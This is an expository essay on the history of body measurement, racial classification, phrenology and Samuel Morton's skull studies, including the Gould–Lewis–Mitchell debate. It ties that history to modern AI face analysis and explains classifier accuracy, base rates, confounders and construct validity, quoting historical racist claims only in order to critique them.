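# Body measurement and racial classification, and AI that infers traits from faces and bodies

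## Measuring bodies, classifying people and inferring character

Anthropometry is the measurement of the human body. Tailors, doctors and furniture designers use it, and most of its uses are harmless. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, however, scientists and governments also measured skulls, noses and faces to sort people into races and to rank their intelligence and character. People now use computer programs to try to make similar inferences from photographs and medical images.

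Craniometry is the measurement of skulls. Anatomists once used it to define and rank races, and researchers still use it to study fossils. Racial typology is the division of humanity into a few fixed physical types. Physiognomy is the belief that a person's face or body reveals their character. It overlapped with phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull shows the strength of separate mental faculties. Physiognomy is by far the oldest of these ideas. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces it to ancient Mesopotamia and cites early critics, including the Greek physician Galen, who complained that physiognomists listed which features went with which characters but never gave the cause.

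Many people still believe that faces reveal personality. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (Jaeger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people and found that 52% held this belief at least weakly. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that impressions of personality based on faces have little or no accuracy, yet people rely on them when they vote, hire and sentence defendants.

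### Blumenbach's five varieties and the meaning of race

Many of the racial categories that later measurers used go back to Johann Friedrich Blumenbach (1752–1840), a physician and anatomist at Göttingen. His 1775 doctoral dissertation, *De generis humani varietate nativa* ("On the Natural Variety of Mankind"), divided humanity into four groups by combinations of head shape, skin colour and hair. He raised the number to five in 1781, but did not name them Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay until the 1795 edition.

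Bowersox's *Blumenbach classifies humanity (1795)* presents, in English translation, a text in which Blumenbach put the Caucasian variety first, as the original form from which the others had diverged. He named it after Mount Caucasus, partly because he thought the region produced the most beautiful people and skulls. But he also warned that the varieties "run into another by insensible degrees", that no single trait distinguished any of them, and that all belonged to one species. In his account, the Fulani, Wolof and Mandinka of West Africa showed how the "Ethiopian" variety shaded into Moors and Arabs.

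Bowersox reads Blumenbach's scheme as a ranking by aesthetic judgement. This reading is open to question because the 1865 English translation uses "beauty" for several different Latin words, and because Blumenbach argued elsewhere that Africans were not inferior in talent or understanding. Either way, the nineteenth-century classifications that built on his scheme were more rigid.

Biological anthropologists today agree with the warning. The American Association of Physical Anthropologists (AAPA, 1996) traced popular ideas of race to these old categories, which were based on skin colour, facial features and the shape and size of the head and body. The association's later *AABA Statement on Race & Racism* (Ackermann, Athreya et al., 2019) explains why the categories are not biologically valid. Most human traits vary continuously and change gradually from place to place. Skin colour depends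 on more than 37 locations in the genome, and light skin evolved both inside and outside Africa. People have to choose where on such a gradient one race ends and the next begins, and societies have chosen differently at different times.

Race can still be visible and have real effects. Laws and institutions have treated people according to racial categories for centuries, and Ackermann and colleagues note that racism damages health. People learn which visible cues their society attaches to each category, and they can often place a stranger in the same category as their neighbours would. Similarly, a listener may reliably identify an accent as "northern" or "southern" even though speech changes a little from each village to the next. A computer can learn the racial convention from labelled photographs, but its success shows only that the labels go with visible cues, not that humanity divides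 into types.

The distinction is still politically contentious in the United States. Live Science's *Scientific consensus shows race is a human invention, not biological reality* responds to a 2025 executive order in which President Trump condemned a Smithsonian exhibition for presenting race as a social construct.

Researchers began using photography alongside calipers early on. In 1877 Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, superimposed portraits of convicts to find the average criminal face. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (Goldenfein, 2019) recounts that the supposed criminal likeness disappeared when the portraits were combined. The table lists that failure among the main steps from Blumenbach's time to the present.

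| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1770s | The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater publishes popular essays on physiognomy |
| 1775–1795 | Blumenbach divides humanity into four, then five, varieties |
| About 1800 | Franz Joseph Gall develops the doctrine later known as phrenology |
| 1839 | Samuel Morton ranks races by the volume of their skulls |
| 1840s | Anders Retzius sorts skulls by the cephalic index: head breadth divided by head length, times 100 |
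| 1870s | Cesare Lombroso describes the "born criminal"; Galton makes his composites |
| 1883 | Alphonse Bertillon introduces body measurement to identify repeat offenders in Paris |
| 1930s–1940s | Nazi officials use skull and face measurements in racial classification |
| 1996, 2019 | American biological anthropologists issue statements against race as a biological division |
| 2016–2018 | Researchers report programs that infer criminality and sexual orientation from photographs |
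| 2026 | Researchers show that commercial image generators draw "gay" and "straight" faces in consistently different ways |

### Recognising a person, assigning a group, inferring a trait

Bertillon measured heads as carefully as any craniometrist, but he did it to identify people who had been arrested before. He recorded ten dimensions, including height, head length and the length of the left foot, and filed them on cards so that police could recognize a man who had previously given another name. The method required no theory about the man's race or honesty.

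This first task, recognition, is to establish who a person is. Current software converts a face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and computes a similarity score between two templates. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one known face (as when a phone unlocks), from identification, which searches a whole database. A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two pictures of the same person. Whether two pictures show the same person is a fact that does not depend on the software.

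Assigning a person to a group, such as an age band, a sex or a race, is a second task, which European law defines separately as "biometric categorisation". The program examines a single image. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by American scientific advisers, stresses that comparing two images and analysing one involve "entirely different machinery". The right answer is also less clear, because it depends on who defined the groups and on whether the labels came from official records, people's own answers or a stranger's quick judgement.

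The third task is to infer a trait such as honesty, intelligence or criminal tendency. This also needs only one image, but the image does not show the trait. The National Academies regard detecting criminality and sexuality from faces as debunked and call it "unethical pseudoscience".

Law and marketing often treat these tasks as one. The Congressional Research Service compares two bills from the same Congress. One defines facial recognition to include systems that infer emotion or associations from a face, while the other covers only systems that establish identity. The Service also notes that companies sometimes sell face-analysis tools as facial recognition. A buyer could then mistake a good record on one task for evidence about another, for example by assuming that a tool with a low error rate at matching passport photographs can also detect honesty.

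### The chain from body to decision

People who judge character from bodies usually measure a person's body, use the result to place the person in a group, attribute a trait to that group and make a decision based on that trait. Some modern programs infer a trait directly from an image, but their training examples still divide people into groups such as "honest" and "dishonest".

Suppose a teacher is deciding which eleven-year-olds may walk home alone after a school trip. The teacher measures the children against a door frame, calls those above 150 centimetres "tall", assumes that tall children are more mature, and lets only those children walk home alone.

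The measurement may be wrong, because one child slouches and another wears thick soles. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to make the general point. Any measured height equals the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

Averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the truth only if the errors above and below the true value balance out. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. An average over thousands of profiles would still be too high, and the error would be larger for men.

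Even perfect measurement would not make a category less arbitrary. A cutoff of 150 centimetres puts children of 149 and 151 centimetres in different groups, although they are closer in height to each other than to most of their own group.

The teacher then infers "mature" from "tall" with no evidence. Height is a proxy here, something measurable used in place of something that nobody measures directly. Proxies are often unavoidable. For example, researchers use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which they can't measure directly. But anyone who uses a proxy should give some evidence that it tracks what it replaces.

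The decision can be unjust even if the earlier steps are correct. Suppose tall children were somewhat more mature on average. A careful short child would still lose her permission because of how other children behave, with no chance to show her own judgement. A height limit on a fairground ride also involves a ruler and a cutoff, but it is there because the safety bar holds bodies of a certain size, so the operator infers nothing about character.

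Jaeger and colleagues describe how British teachers in the 1890s were encouraged to pick out "feeble-minded" children, who supposedly would not benefit from education. The teachers' prompts included whether a child looked "stupid or bright".

### How a classifier learns, and what its scores mean

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories after learning from labelled examples. To separate smokers from non-smokers by their photographs, for example, developers collect pictures and label each one correctly. The program turns a picture into numbers, combines them into a score between 0 and 1, compares the score with the label, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test it on pictures that were not used in training. They typically don't specify which features the program should use, so it may come to rely on stained teeth, which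 camera was used, or the wall behind the person.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the program labels correctly. In a test of six photographs, for example, the three smokers might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three non-smokers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If the developers label everyone above 0.5 a smoker, the program gets four of six right, an accuracy of 67%.

The area under the curve (AUC) requires no cutoff. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The six photographs make nine pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker, and the smoker has the higher score in seven of them. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the program ranks such pairs, but people at a border or a job interview do not arrive in pairs with one member from each group.

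The probability that a flagged person has a trait depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the population tested. Suppose 1 person in 100 has the trait, and a test correctly classifies 90% of people who have it and 90% of people who do not. Among 1,000 people, the test correctly flags 9 of the 10 with the trait and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 flagged people, about 8%, have it. A program that classified everyone as lacking the trait would be 99% accurate.

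Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A correlation can be statistically significant and still weak. Among 2,624 people, Jaeger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between the belief that biology determines personality and the belief that faces reveal it. With a sample that large, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the square of 0.16 is about 0.026, so differences in one belief account for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

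A confounder is another difference between the groups being compared that can explain the result. In the smoking example, suppose there are 100 photographs of each group, and 80 of the smokers but only 20 of the non-smokers stood outdoors. A program that ignored faces and labelled every outdoor picture "smoker" and every other picture "non-smoker" would be right about 80 smokers and 80 non-smokers, an accuracy of 80%. If the developers photographed everyone again in front of the same grey wall, the program would give everyone the same label and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

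Classifiers can accurately sort faces by a trait that none of the faces has. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image generators from Google and OpenAI to make AI-generated faces look gay or straight, then trained separate classifiers to tell the two sets apart. The classifiers were 83% to 88% accurate on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. When both sets came from the same request, accuracy was 50% to 53%. The faces belonged to no real people, so there was no sexual orientation to detect. The classifiers had learned to recognize how the generators depict a stereotype. The overall finding held after controlling for background, zoom and expression.

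### Whether a score measures what its makers claim

Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is an idea, such as intelligence or honesty, that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on policing as well as on crime, so a score that predicts arrests well could still be a poor predictor of reoffending.

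*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which follows Jacobs and Wallach's scheme, divides validity into several parts, including whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct, whether it agrees with other measures of it, whether it also picks up something else, and whether it predicts what it should. A classifier's accuracy bears mainly on prediction. Andrews and colleagues object that several face-reading studies nonetheless treated accuracy as confirmation that face and character share a cause. The example of the outdoor smokers shows why accuracy does not establish a shared cause.

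The same scores can also be valid for one construct and invalid for another. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents GlanceFace, a model that predicts personality traits from facial images. Its developers state that the predictions "reflect perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality" and warn against high-stakes use. Asking strangers for their impressions would test how well the model predicts those impressions. An employer who treated the scores as facts about an applicant would need evidence about how applicants behave.

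A disparity audit checks whether a system's errors or selection rates differ between groups, while a validity audit checks whether the system measures what it claims to measure. A program that assigned honesty scores at random would, over enough people, produce similar results for every group and pass the disparity audit, but it would fail the validity audit because its scores would be unrelated to honesty.

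## Phrenology and character read from the skull

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician in Vienna, proposed the brain as the kind of cause that Galen had found missing from physiognomy. Dempsey-Jones (2018), in *Neuroscientists put the dubious theory of 'phrenology' through rigorous testing*, dates Gall's doctrine to 1796. Gall lectured on it across Europe with his assistant Johann Spurzheim, who later broke with him, took the doctrine to Britain and popularised the name phrenology.

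Phrenologists held that the mind consists of separate inborn faculties. Gall listed 27, among them parental love, pride, musical talent and an impulse to murder. Phrenologists believed that each faculty had its own organ, meaning a particular patch of the brain, and that the larger the organ, the stronger the faculty. They also believed that a child's soft skull took the shape of the organs beneath it as the brain grew, so a strong faculty left a bump and a weak one left a flat spot. Anyone who accepted these claims could feel a stranger's head and infer their character from its shape.

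Later phrenologists revised the list, and by 1834 Combe's *Elements of Phrenology* listed 35 organs. They placed the drives that people share with animals mostly at the back and sides of the head, and the moral sentiments at the top. They placed the intellectual faculties at the front, from the hairline to just below the eyes, according to a 2015 essay in the French online magazine *La Vie des idées*.

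### Which steps survived

Different parts of the brain do different work, but Gall's map of them was wrong. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in one part of the brain, and in 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described a second language area. Both areas lie roughly around the ear. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, point out that phrenologists put the organ of Language below the eye. Gall's list of faculties was no more accurate than his map. Some faculties, such as caution and skill at arithmetic, have rough counterparts in modern brain research, but neuroscientists do not attribute pride or thrift to a single area of the brain.

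The size of a brain structure is sometimes associated with a skill. Parker Jones and colleagues cite research that found structural differences in the hippocampi of taxi drivers, who rely on their memory for routes. But the hippocampus lies deep inside the brain and cannot be felt through the scalp.

The claim that the skull's shape matches the brain's was the weakest of the four. Bone varies in thickness, and above the eyes it contains air-filled cavities called the frontal sinuses. Phrenologists had placed several organs behind this part of the skull, so a bulge they read as a sign of talent might come from a sinus instead of the brain. Sir William Hamilton, an Edinburgh philosopher, made the sinuses one of his main arguments against phrenology, and Trinity College's *Hamilton on Phrenology* lists the paper he published on them in 1845.

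### Striking cases and saving explanations

Gall said he had noticed as a schoolboy that classmates who memorised easily had prominent eyes. He later looked for people with a conspicuous talent or vice and felt their heads for a feature they shared. His successors worked in much the same way, probing the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows to find the organ of Amativeness, or sexual feeling. To find Combativeness, they looked for flat places on the heads of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they assumed to be peaceable.

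This method finds cases that agree with a theory and misses the ones that don't. Suppose a phrenologist examines 30 pickpockets and finds a bump above the ear on 20 of them. This isn't evidence that the bump is linked to stealing until someone also examines 30 bakers, because 20 of them might have the bump too. Examining more heads does not help without this comparison. George Murray Paterson, a surgeon with the East India Company, said that examining over 3,000 heads around the British Empire had convinced him of phrenology.

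Phrenologists also often knew something about people before judging their character. In 1835 George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer who became phrenology's leading advocate in Britain, examined an 18-year-old in Newcastle Gaol and found his Destructiveness "very large". Combe knew at least that he was examining a prisoner. In 1839 he attributed former president John Quincy Adams's reluctance to abolish slavery in Washington to a shortage of Conscientiousness. He had not met Adams, but he had seen a bust of him and already knew his opinion on the question.

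When a person's skull did not match their character, phrenologists could point to other organs. They could say that a gentle man with large Destructiveness had even larger Benevolence to restrain it. Thirty-five organs, each marked only "large" or "small", allow more than 34 billion combinations, so a phrenologist who already knew someone's character could nearly always find a combination that explained it.

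### Combe and the heads of nations

Phrenologists extended the method from individuals to races by treating a few skulls as typical of a whole people. Combe did this most prominently in *Crania Americana* (1839), in which the Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton ranked races by skull volume. Poskett recounts in *National Types* that Morton invited Combe, who was touring the United States, to write an appendix. In the 23-page appendix, Combe argued that without phrenology the skulls were "mere facts in Natural History" that revealed nothing about a people's mental qualities.

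Combe persuaded Morton to add a life-size picture of a Swiss skull, marked with the regions for intellect and moral sentiment, so that readers could compare it by eye with the Native American skulls. This single skull represented Europeans in general. The book also has a table of phrenological measurements for 100 Native American skulls, given to two decimal places for organs such as Self-esteem, Veneration and Hope. Even if the measurements were accurate, they could not show that any part of the skull was related to the trait assigned to it.

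In 1840 the *American Journal of Science* printed an unsigned 35-page review by Combe that praised the book for connecting regions of the brain with the mental qualities of Native Americans. Combe explained to Morton that his name "would have injured its influence", since readers would have seen that a contributor was reviewing his own book.

While writing the review, Combe found that some skulls did not fit his theory. Morton had described the ancient Peruvians as having small heads with sloping foreheads, and denied that the heads had been artificially deformed. Yet he credited the same people with the monuments at Tiwanaku, near Lake Titicaca. By Combe's rules, people with such heads could not have produced such a civilisation. He suggested that binding in infancy might have displaced parts of the brain without destroying them, and he pressed Morton to reconcile the facts. Morton gave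 way and offered to retract his whole interpretation in print. Combe thought this too damaging and edited the letter down to a brief correction saying that the skull in question was not typical of the nation.

Combe was probably right that the skulls had been altered, because archaeologists have since found that people in the region bound infants' heads. But he reached this conclusion because he needed it to defend phrenology. If the skulls had been large, he would have had no reason to ask whether anyone had altered them.

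Phrenologists disagreed about slavery but shared most of their assumptions about race. Poskett traces the argument through private letters in *Phrenology, Correspondence, and the Global Politics of Reform, 1815-1848*. Charles Caldwell, a Kentucky phrenologist who owned slaves, told Combe that large "animal organs" at the back of the head made Africans unfit for freedom. Combe agreed that Africans were inferior but wrote in the margin that "this is not the question". He thought their heads showed that they were mild and intelligent, and that they would shed no blood if their owners freed them and others treated them justly. An article in Edinburgh's *Phrenological Journal* applied the method to slaveholders, arguing that people with average faculties could not be trusted to treat slaves humanely.

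Combe still favoured sending freed slaves to Liberia, partly because he doubted that the races could live together as equals. Lucretia Mott, an American abolitionist who also took up phrenology, tried to talk him out of it. The University of Warwick describes a plaster cast of the head of Eustache Belin, who escaped to France during the Haitian Revolution and won a prize for virtue there. Copies circulated around the Atlantic, and people on both sides of the abolition debate cited them. Poskett, quoted by the University of Cambridge, concludes that antislavery men such as Combe nonetheless "allowed scientific racism to flourish".

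### Experiments on animals and a test with brain scans

Scientists attacked phrenology from early on. In 1815 the anatomist John Gordon called it "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end" in the *Edinburgh Review*. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to give it a section, so phrenologists held their own meetings at the same times and in the same towns.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens supplied the best-known experimental evidence against Gall's theory in the 1820s. He removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and observed what the surviving animals could no longer do. Animals without a cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain where Gall had placed the sexual instinct, lost the ability to coordinate their movements. When Flourens cut away the cerebral hemispheres a slice at a time, perception and will seemed to weaken together,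 whereas Gall's theory implied that separate faculties would disappear one by one. Flourens concluded that the hemispheres acted as a whole.

Flourens's result for the cerebellum has held up well, but his conclusion about the hemispheres went too far. Gall objected that such surgery injured every organ at once, and the objection had some merit, since a bird's brain is small and Flourens's cuts were crude. Broca later showed that damage to one part of the hemispheres could take away speech and leave much else intact. Gordon had made a similar mistake, arguing that surgeons had removed pieces from almost every region of the brain without affecting the mind. Phrenology's critics were right to reject it, but some of them also rejected its nearly correct idea that different parts of the brain have different mental functions.

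Unlike the work described above, a 2018 study by Parker Jones and colleagues tested bumps against character in a large number of people. It used MRI scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The researchers' software extracted the outer surface of each head, aligned the heads to a common template and calculated the scalp's curvature at 40,962 points. The researchers smoothed these values over an area about half a fingertip wide and ignored everything below the nose.

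UK Biobank does not directly measure faculties such as Destructiveness, so the researchers chose stand-ins for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties from its questionnaires and cognitive tests.

| Faculty | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Amativeness (sexual impulse) | Lifetime number of sexual partners |
| Destructiveness (murder, meat-eating) | How often the person ate beef |
| Acquisitiveness (theft, sense of property) | Number of vehicles in the household |
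| Cautiousness | Drinking alcohol less often |
| Memory for words | Words beginning with "s" produced in one minute |

The researchers dropped 12 of the 23 because of small numbers, nearly all of them occupations, such as banker for pride and lawyer for combativeness. For the rest, they tested whether the stand-in was associated with the curvature at each point on the head, allowing for age and sex. With 40,962 points, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 2,000 associations per faculty by chance alone, so they used a much stricter one. They found no significant association anywhere on the head. The faint, non-significant pattern for sexual partners was at the front of the head, while phrenologists had placed Amativeness at the back.

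The stand-ins limit what this result can show. The researchers say they chose them "in a spirit of *mirth*", and the number of cars in a household is a poor measure of an urge to steal. Their other test, which did not use the stand-ins, compared the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded brain surface beneath it and found almost no relation. The paper gives the largest share of variation explained as 0.025%, but also reports that 97.5% remained unexplained, which would make the share 2.5%. Either figure is tiny. If bumps on the scalp do not follow the brain, phrenology would still be wrong even with a better questionnaire.

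Parker Jones and colleagues allow for exceptions. In hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, head size can reflect a condition that affects the mind. Good childhood nutrition could also be a confounder, since it might increase both skull growth and test scores.

### Why people kept paying

Phrenology was a successful business. Poskett notes that Combe's *The Constitution of Man* had sold more than 300,000 copies by 1900, compared with about 50,000 for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. More than 500 people attended Combe's lectures in Philadelphia, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. In New York, the brothers Orson and Lorenzo Fowler built a publishing firm on phrenology and sold readings. Their 1850 "self-instructor", which UNC Libraries holds, taught buyers to chart other people's characters. Foster's *Practical Phrenology Simplified* included a printed form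 with a blank for the subject's name and a scale from one to eight for each organ.

Travelling lecturers took phrenology much further afield. RealClearBooks' *The Lost Art of Reading Bumps* (2019) describes W.D. Maxwell, a Barbadian who lectured in Barbados in 1868 and later examined heads in England. A man whose head he had measured wrote to the *Barbados Times* to praise the new science.

Phrenologists also sold readings as a guide to choosing a spouse, a trade or an employee. Some employers asked applicants for a phrenologist's report on their honesty and diligence, as they might have asked for a letter of reference. It is hard to say how common this was, but the reports appealed to employers because they had to choose between strangers, and a phrenologist offered an answer within minutes.

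The employer also could not easily tell if the answer was worthless. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants would make good clerks. If a phrenologist picks ten at random, about eight will turn out well, and the employer may credit the reading. He never finds out how the people he turned away would have worked. Some customers did test phrenologists. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mixed Bag #18* describes the historian Courtney Thompson's research on these tests in nineteenth-century America, and argues that these users helped to keep the practice going. A customer who recognised himself in a flattering description could easily count that as a successful test.

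Demand therefore lasted long after most scientists had lost interest. Even after the theory had been refuted, people still wanted to judge strangers quickly and enjoyed hearing about themselves. Fowler & Wells was still publishing Combe's *Lectures on phrenology* in 1889, and phrenological books appeared in Tokyo in 1918 and Shanghai in 1923. A photograph from 1931 shows a woman sitting under a psychograph, a machine that automated the measuring. The British Phrenological Society did not close until 1967, 152 years after Gordon's review.

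Phone apps now serve the second of these markets. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a test of a face-reading app using two selfies taken in the same clothes and light. The app classified the writer as a bear, a steady guardian with a "choleric-melancholic" temperament, when his expression was neutral, and as a horse when he smiled.

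## Samuel Morton's skulls and the ranking of races by brain size

Phrenologists compared parts of the skull, but ranking people by the size of the whole brain was simpler. Samuel Morton (1799–1851), the Philadelphia physician whose *Crania Americana* included Combe's phrenological appendix, measured cranial capacity, the volume of the space that holds the brain. This is a reasonable proxy for brain size. Morton averaged it for each of five races, and his table became the century's best-known attempt to rank races by numbers.

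According to the Penn Museum, Morton said he began collecting in 1830, when he needed skulls of the five races for a lecture and could neither buy nor borrow them. By 1849 he had 867. He travelled little and relied on others to send him skulls. A colonial physician in Liberia supplied some of the African ones, and George Gliddon, an Englishman who lectured on ancient Egypt, shipped him a hundred skulls and mummified heads.

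### Pepper seed and lead shot

For *Crania Americana*, Morton and an assistant filled each braincase with white pepper seed, poured the seed into a measuring tube and read the volume in cubic inches. The seeds were light, uneven in size and easy to compress, so the result depended on how tightly they were packed. Morton noticed that his figures were unreliable, and by the spring of 1841 he had begun to remeasure the skulls himself with lead shot.

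Morton sorted the skulls into Blumenbach's five varieties but, unlike Blumenbach, thought the varieties had been distinct from the start. Late in life he argued that they were separate species.

In 1839 Morton reported average skull capacities by race, based on 256 skulls. Caucasians came first with 87 cubic inches (about 1.4 litres), followed by Mongolians with 83, Malays with 81, Native Americans with 80 and "Ethiopians", his name for Africans, with 78. In 1849 he published measurements of more than 600 skulls, made with lead shot. The averages were now 85 for Malays, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans, who replaced Africans in last place.

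Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, give the Caucasian average for 1849 as 92. But Richards, in *The beautiful skulls of Schiller and the Georgian girl*, describes 92 as the average of the highest Caucasian subgroup, Morton's "Teutonic family", which included Germans and the English. Morton refused to average all the Caucasians because his many Indian and Egyptian skulls would have outweighed the European ones. Yet he included many small Peruvian skulls in his Native American average. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015), in *Gould on Morton, Redux*, agree with Morton's critics that treating the two groups differently was inconsistent.

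### How slavery's defenders used the ranking

Morton's book opens with descriptions of each race's mind. He wrote that Caucasians attain "the highest intellectual endowments" and described Africans as "joyous, flexible, and indolent". He took such judgements from travellers, missionaries and popular opinion, and had no test of anyone's intelligence.

Historians disagree about how closely Morton tied intelligence to skull size. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he equated the two. The Peruvian skulls that had troubled Combe did not fit such a view, because the Inca skulls among them averaged only 73 cubic inches, yet Morton thought the Incas' civilisation superior to most others. But Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, points out that Morton's opinion of each race's mind closely matched his ranking of the races by skull size.

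In *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844), Morton argued that racial differences could not change over time, and added that Black people had been "servants and slaves" in ancient Egypt too. He corresponded with John Calhoun, a leading political defender of slavery, and sent him his major works. When Morton died, a medical journal in Charleston, South Carolina, praised his research for having "given to the negro his true position as an inferior race". His followers, who called themselves the American School of Ethnology, continued to promote scientific racism through the Civil War. Morton was largely forgotten by the end of the century, as evolutionary theory displaced the idea of separately created races.

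### Gould's charge of unconscious bias

Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, revived interest in Morton with an article in *Science* in 1978 and a bestselling book, *The Mismeasure of Man*, in 1981. He compared the measurements Morton made with seed to those he made with shot, but did not measure any skulls himself. He reasoned that a person can pack seed loosely or tightly without noticing, but has little room to do so with shot. Gould accepted the shot measurements as accurate to within one cubic inch.

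If seed just gave low readings, the switch to shot should have raised every race's average by about the same amount. Gould calculated that it raised the average by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and 1.8 for Caucasians. He suspected that Morton had underfilled African skulls when measuring with seed. In a scenario that Gould called "plausible", Morton fills a large African skull lightly, then takes a small Caucasian one, shakes it hard and pushes more seed in with his thumb.

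Gould thought Morton's bias was unconscious and did not accuse him of fraud. He praised Morton for publishing his data so that others could check it.

Morton had published individual seed measurements only for Native Americans. For the other races he gave the average, largest and smallest measurements. Gould therefore had to work out from the 1849 catalogue which skulls Morton had already owned in 1839. He identified 18 African skulls, whose average by shot was about 83.4, and subtracted the 1839 seed average of 78 to get a difference of 5.4. But the seed average came from 29 skulls, so the two averages were not for the same set of skulls.

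### What the remeasurements could and could not settle

John Michael, then an undergraduate at Macalester College, remeasured many of the skulls and in 1988 reported that Morton's figures were mostly accurate. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Skull study unearths biases* (2011), other scholars doubted Michael's accuracy because he was a student.

Lewis and colleagues remeasured a larger sample, 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a capacity, and found that he had clearly mismeasured seven, or about 2%. Three of those seven figures were too high. They were for a Seminole, an African, and an Egyptian whom Morton had classed as "Negro". A man trying to shrink the skulls of other races would be expected to make the opposite error. The other four figures were too low, and all were for Native Americans, who made up a large part of the collection. Lewis and colleagues concluded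 that Morton's results were reliable despite his prejudices.

They had checked the shot measurements, though, which Gould had never questioned. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, object that remeasuring the skulls could not refute an argument that took the shot figures as correct. Kaplan and colleagues make the same objection. It is a good one, because new measurements cannot show how Morton packed the seed into the skulls.

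Lewis and colleagues also attributed Gould's figures to erratic results from seed. Among Native American skulls measured both ways, the change from seed to shot ranged from a fall of 10 cubic inches to a rise of 12. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether such errors could account for the African figure. They repeatedly drew 18 of these skulls at random and calculated the average change. It exceeded 5 cubic inches far less than 1% of the time, because errors in both directions mostly cancel out in a group of 18. So random error in the seed measurements was a poor explanation, at least on its own.

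Gould also made mistakes. He wrote that Morton never calculated averages for separate Native American peoples, and that this hid the large skulls of the Iroquois. Lewis and colleagues found at least twelve such averages in *Crania Americana*, including one for the Iroquois. Gould also recalculated the 1849 average for all Native Americans and got 86 cubic inches instead of Morton's 79. He took the mean of the averages for separate peoples, left out peoples represented by fewer than four skulls, and used only skulls that Morton had also measured with seed. Without the seed restriction, the figure falls to about 83.

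In *Remeasuring man* (2014), the philosopher Michael Weisberg concedes that Gould made errors and sometimes overstated his case, but argues that the evidence of bias in Morton's seed measurements still holds.

### The borrowed skulls and Morton's notes

Mitchell, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, found new evidence in Morton's copy of his 1840 catalogue. Morton had written the capacities of at least 51 skulls, none of them Native American, beside the printed entries. Mitchell had good reasons to think these were the missing seed measurements. Morton had not yet switched to shot, and the numbers differed from the shot figures he later published for the same skulls. The notes also included measurements of two skulls that belonged to Combe, which Morton had measured for *Crania Americana* but never acquired.

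Seed and shot measurements of the same African and Caucasian skulls could be compared for the first time. The table shows the average increase, in cubic inches, from the seed measurement to the shot measurement.

| Morton's race | Gould's estimate | Same skulls compared | Skulls compared, out of the 1839 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | +5.4 | +1.9 | 5 of 29 |
| Caucasian | +1.8 | +3.4 | 22 of 52 |
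| Native American | +2.2 | +2.2 | 111 of 147 |
| Malay | not calculated | +4.3 | 13 of 18 |
| Mongolian | not calculated | +2.0 | 2 of 10 |

In these skulls, measuring with seed had understated the Caucasian volumes by more than the African ones, the reverse of what Gould suspected. Mitchell found no statistically significant difference between the races, apart from a higher figure for Malays that depended on a single skull.

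Five African skulls are a very small sample, and the seed measurements of the other 24 are still missing. Some may have been on loose notes that Morton attached to the pages with red wax, but only the wax stains remain. For Gould's figure of 5.4 cubic inches to be right for all 29 skulls, the measurements of the missing 24 would need to have risen by an average of about 6.1 cubic inches. That would be surprising, since the largest rise among the five was 4, but it is not impossible. Mitchell finds no evidence for Gould's claim in the known data but accepts that it "may yet stand".

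He thinks a more likely explanation is that Morton borrowed skulls in 1839. By Gould's own count, Morton later remeasured only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian ones. The rest belonged to colleagues and did not appear in his later tables. One was Combe's Swiss skull, and Gould later used its picture from *Crania Americana* on the cover of his book.

This explanation works only if the borrowed African skulls were unusually small. If seed understated the 18 remeasured skulls by 1.9 cubic inches, their average by seed was about 81.5. To bring the average of all 29 down to 78, the other 11 must have averaged about 72, which is 9 cubic inches less. Gould had considered this possibility and thought it far-fetched. It is less far-fetched if some of the 18 skulls he picked out were the wrong ones, as Mitchell suspects, or if the borrowed skulls came mostly from women or small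 people, but nobody can check without the borrowed skulls.

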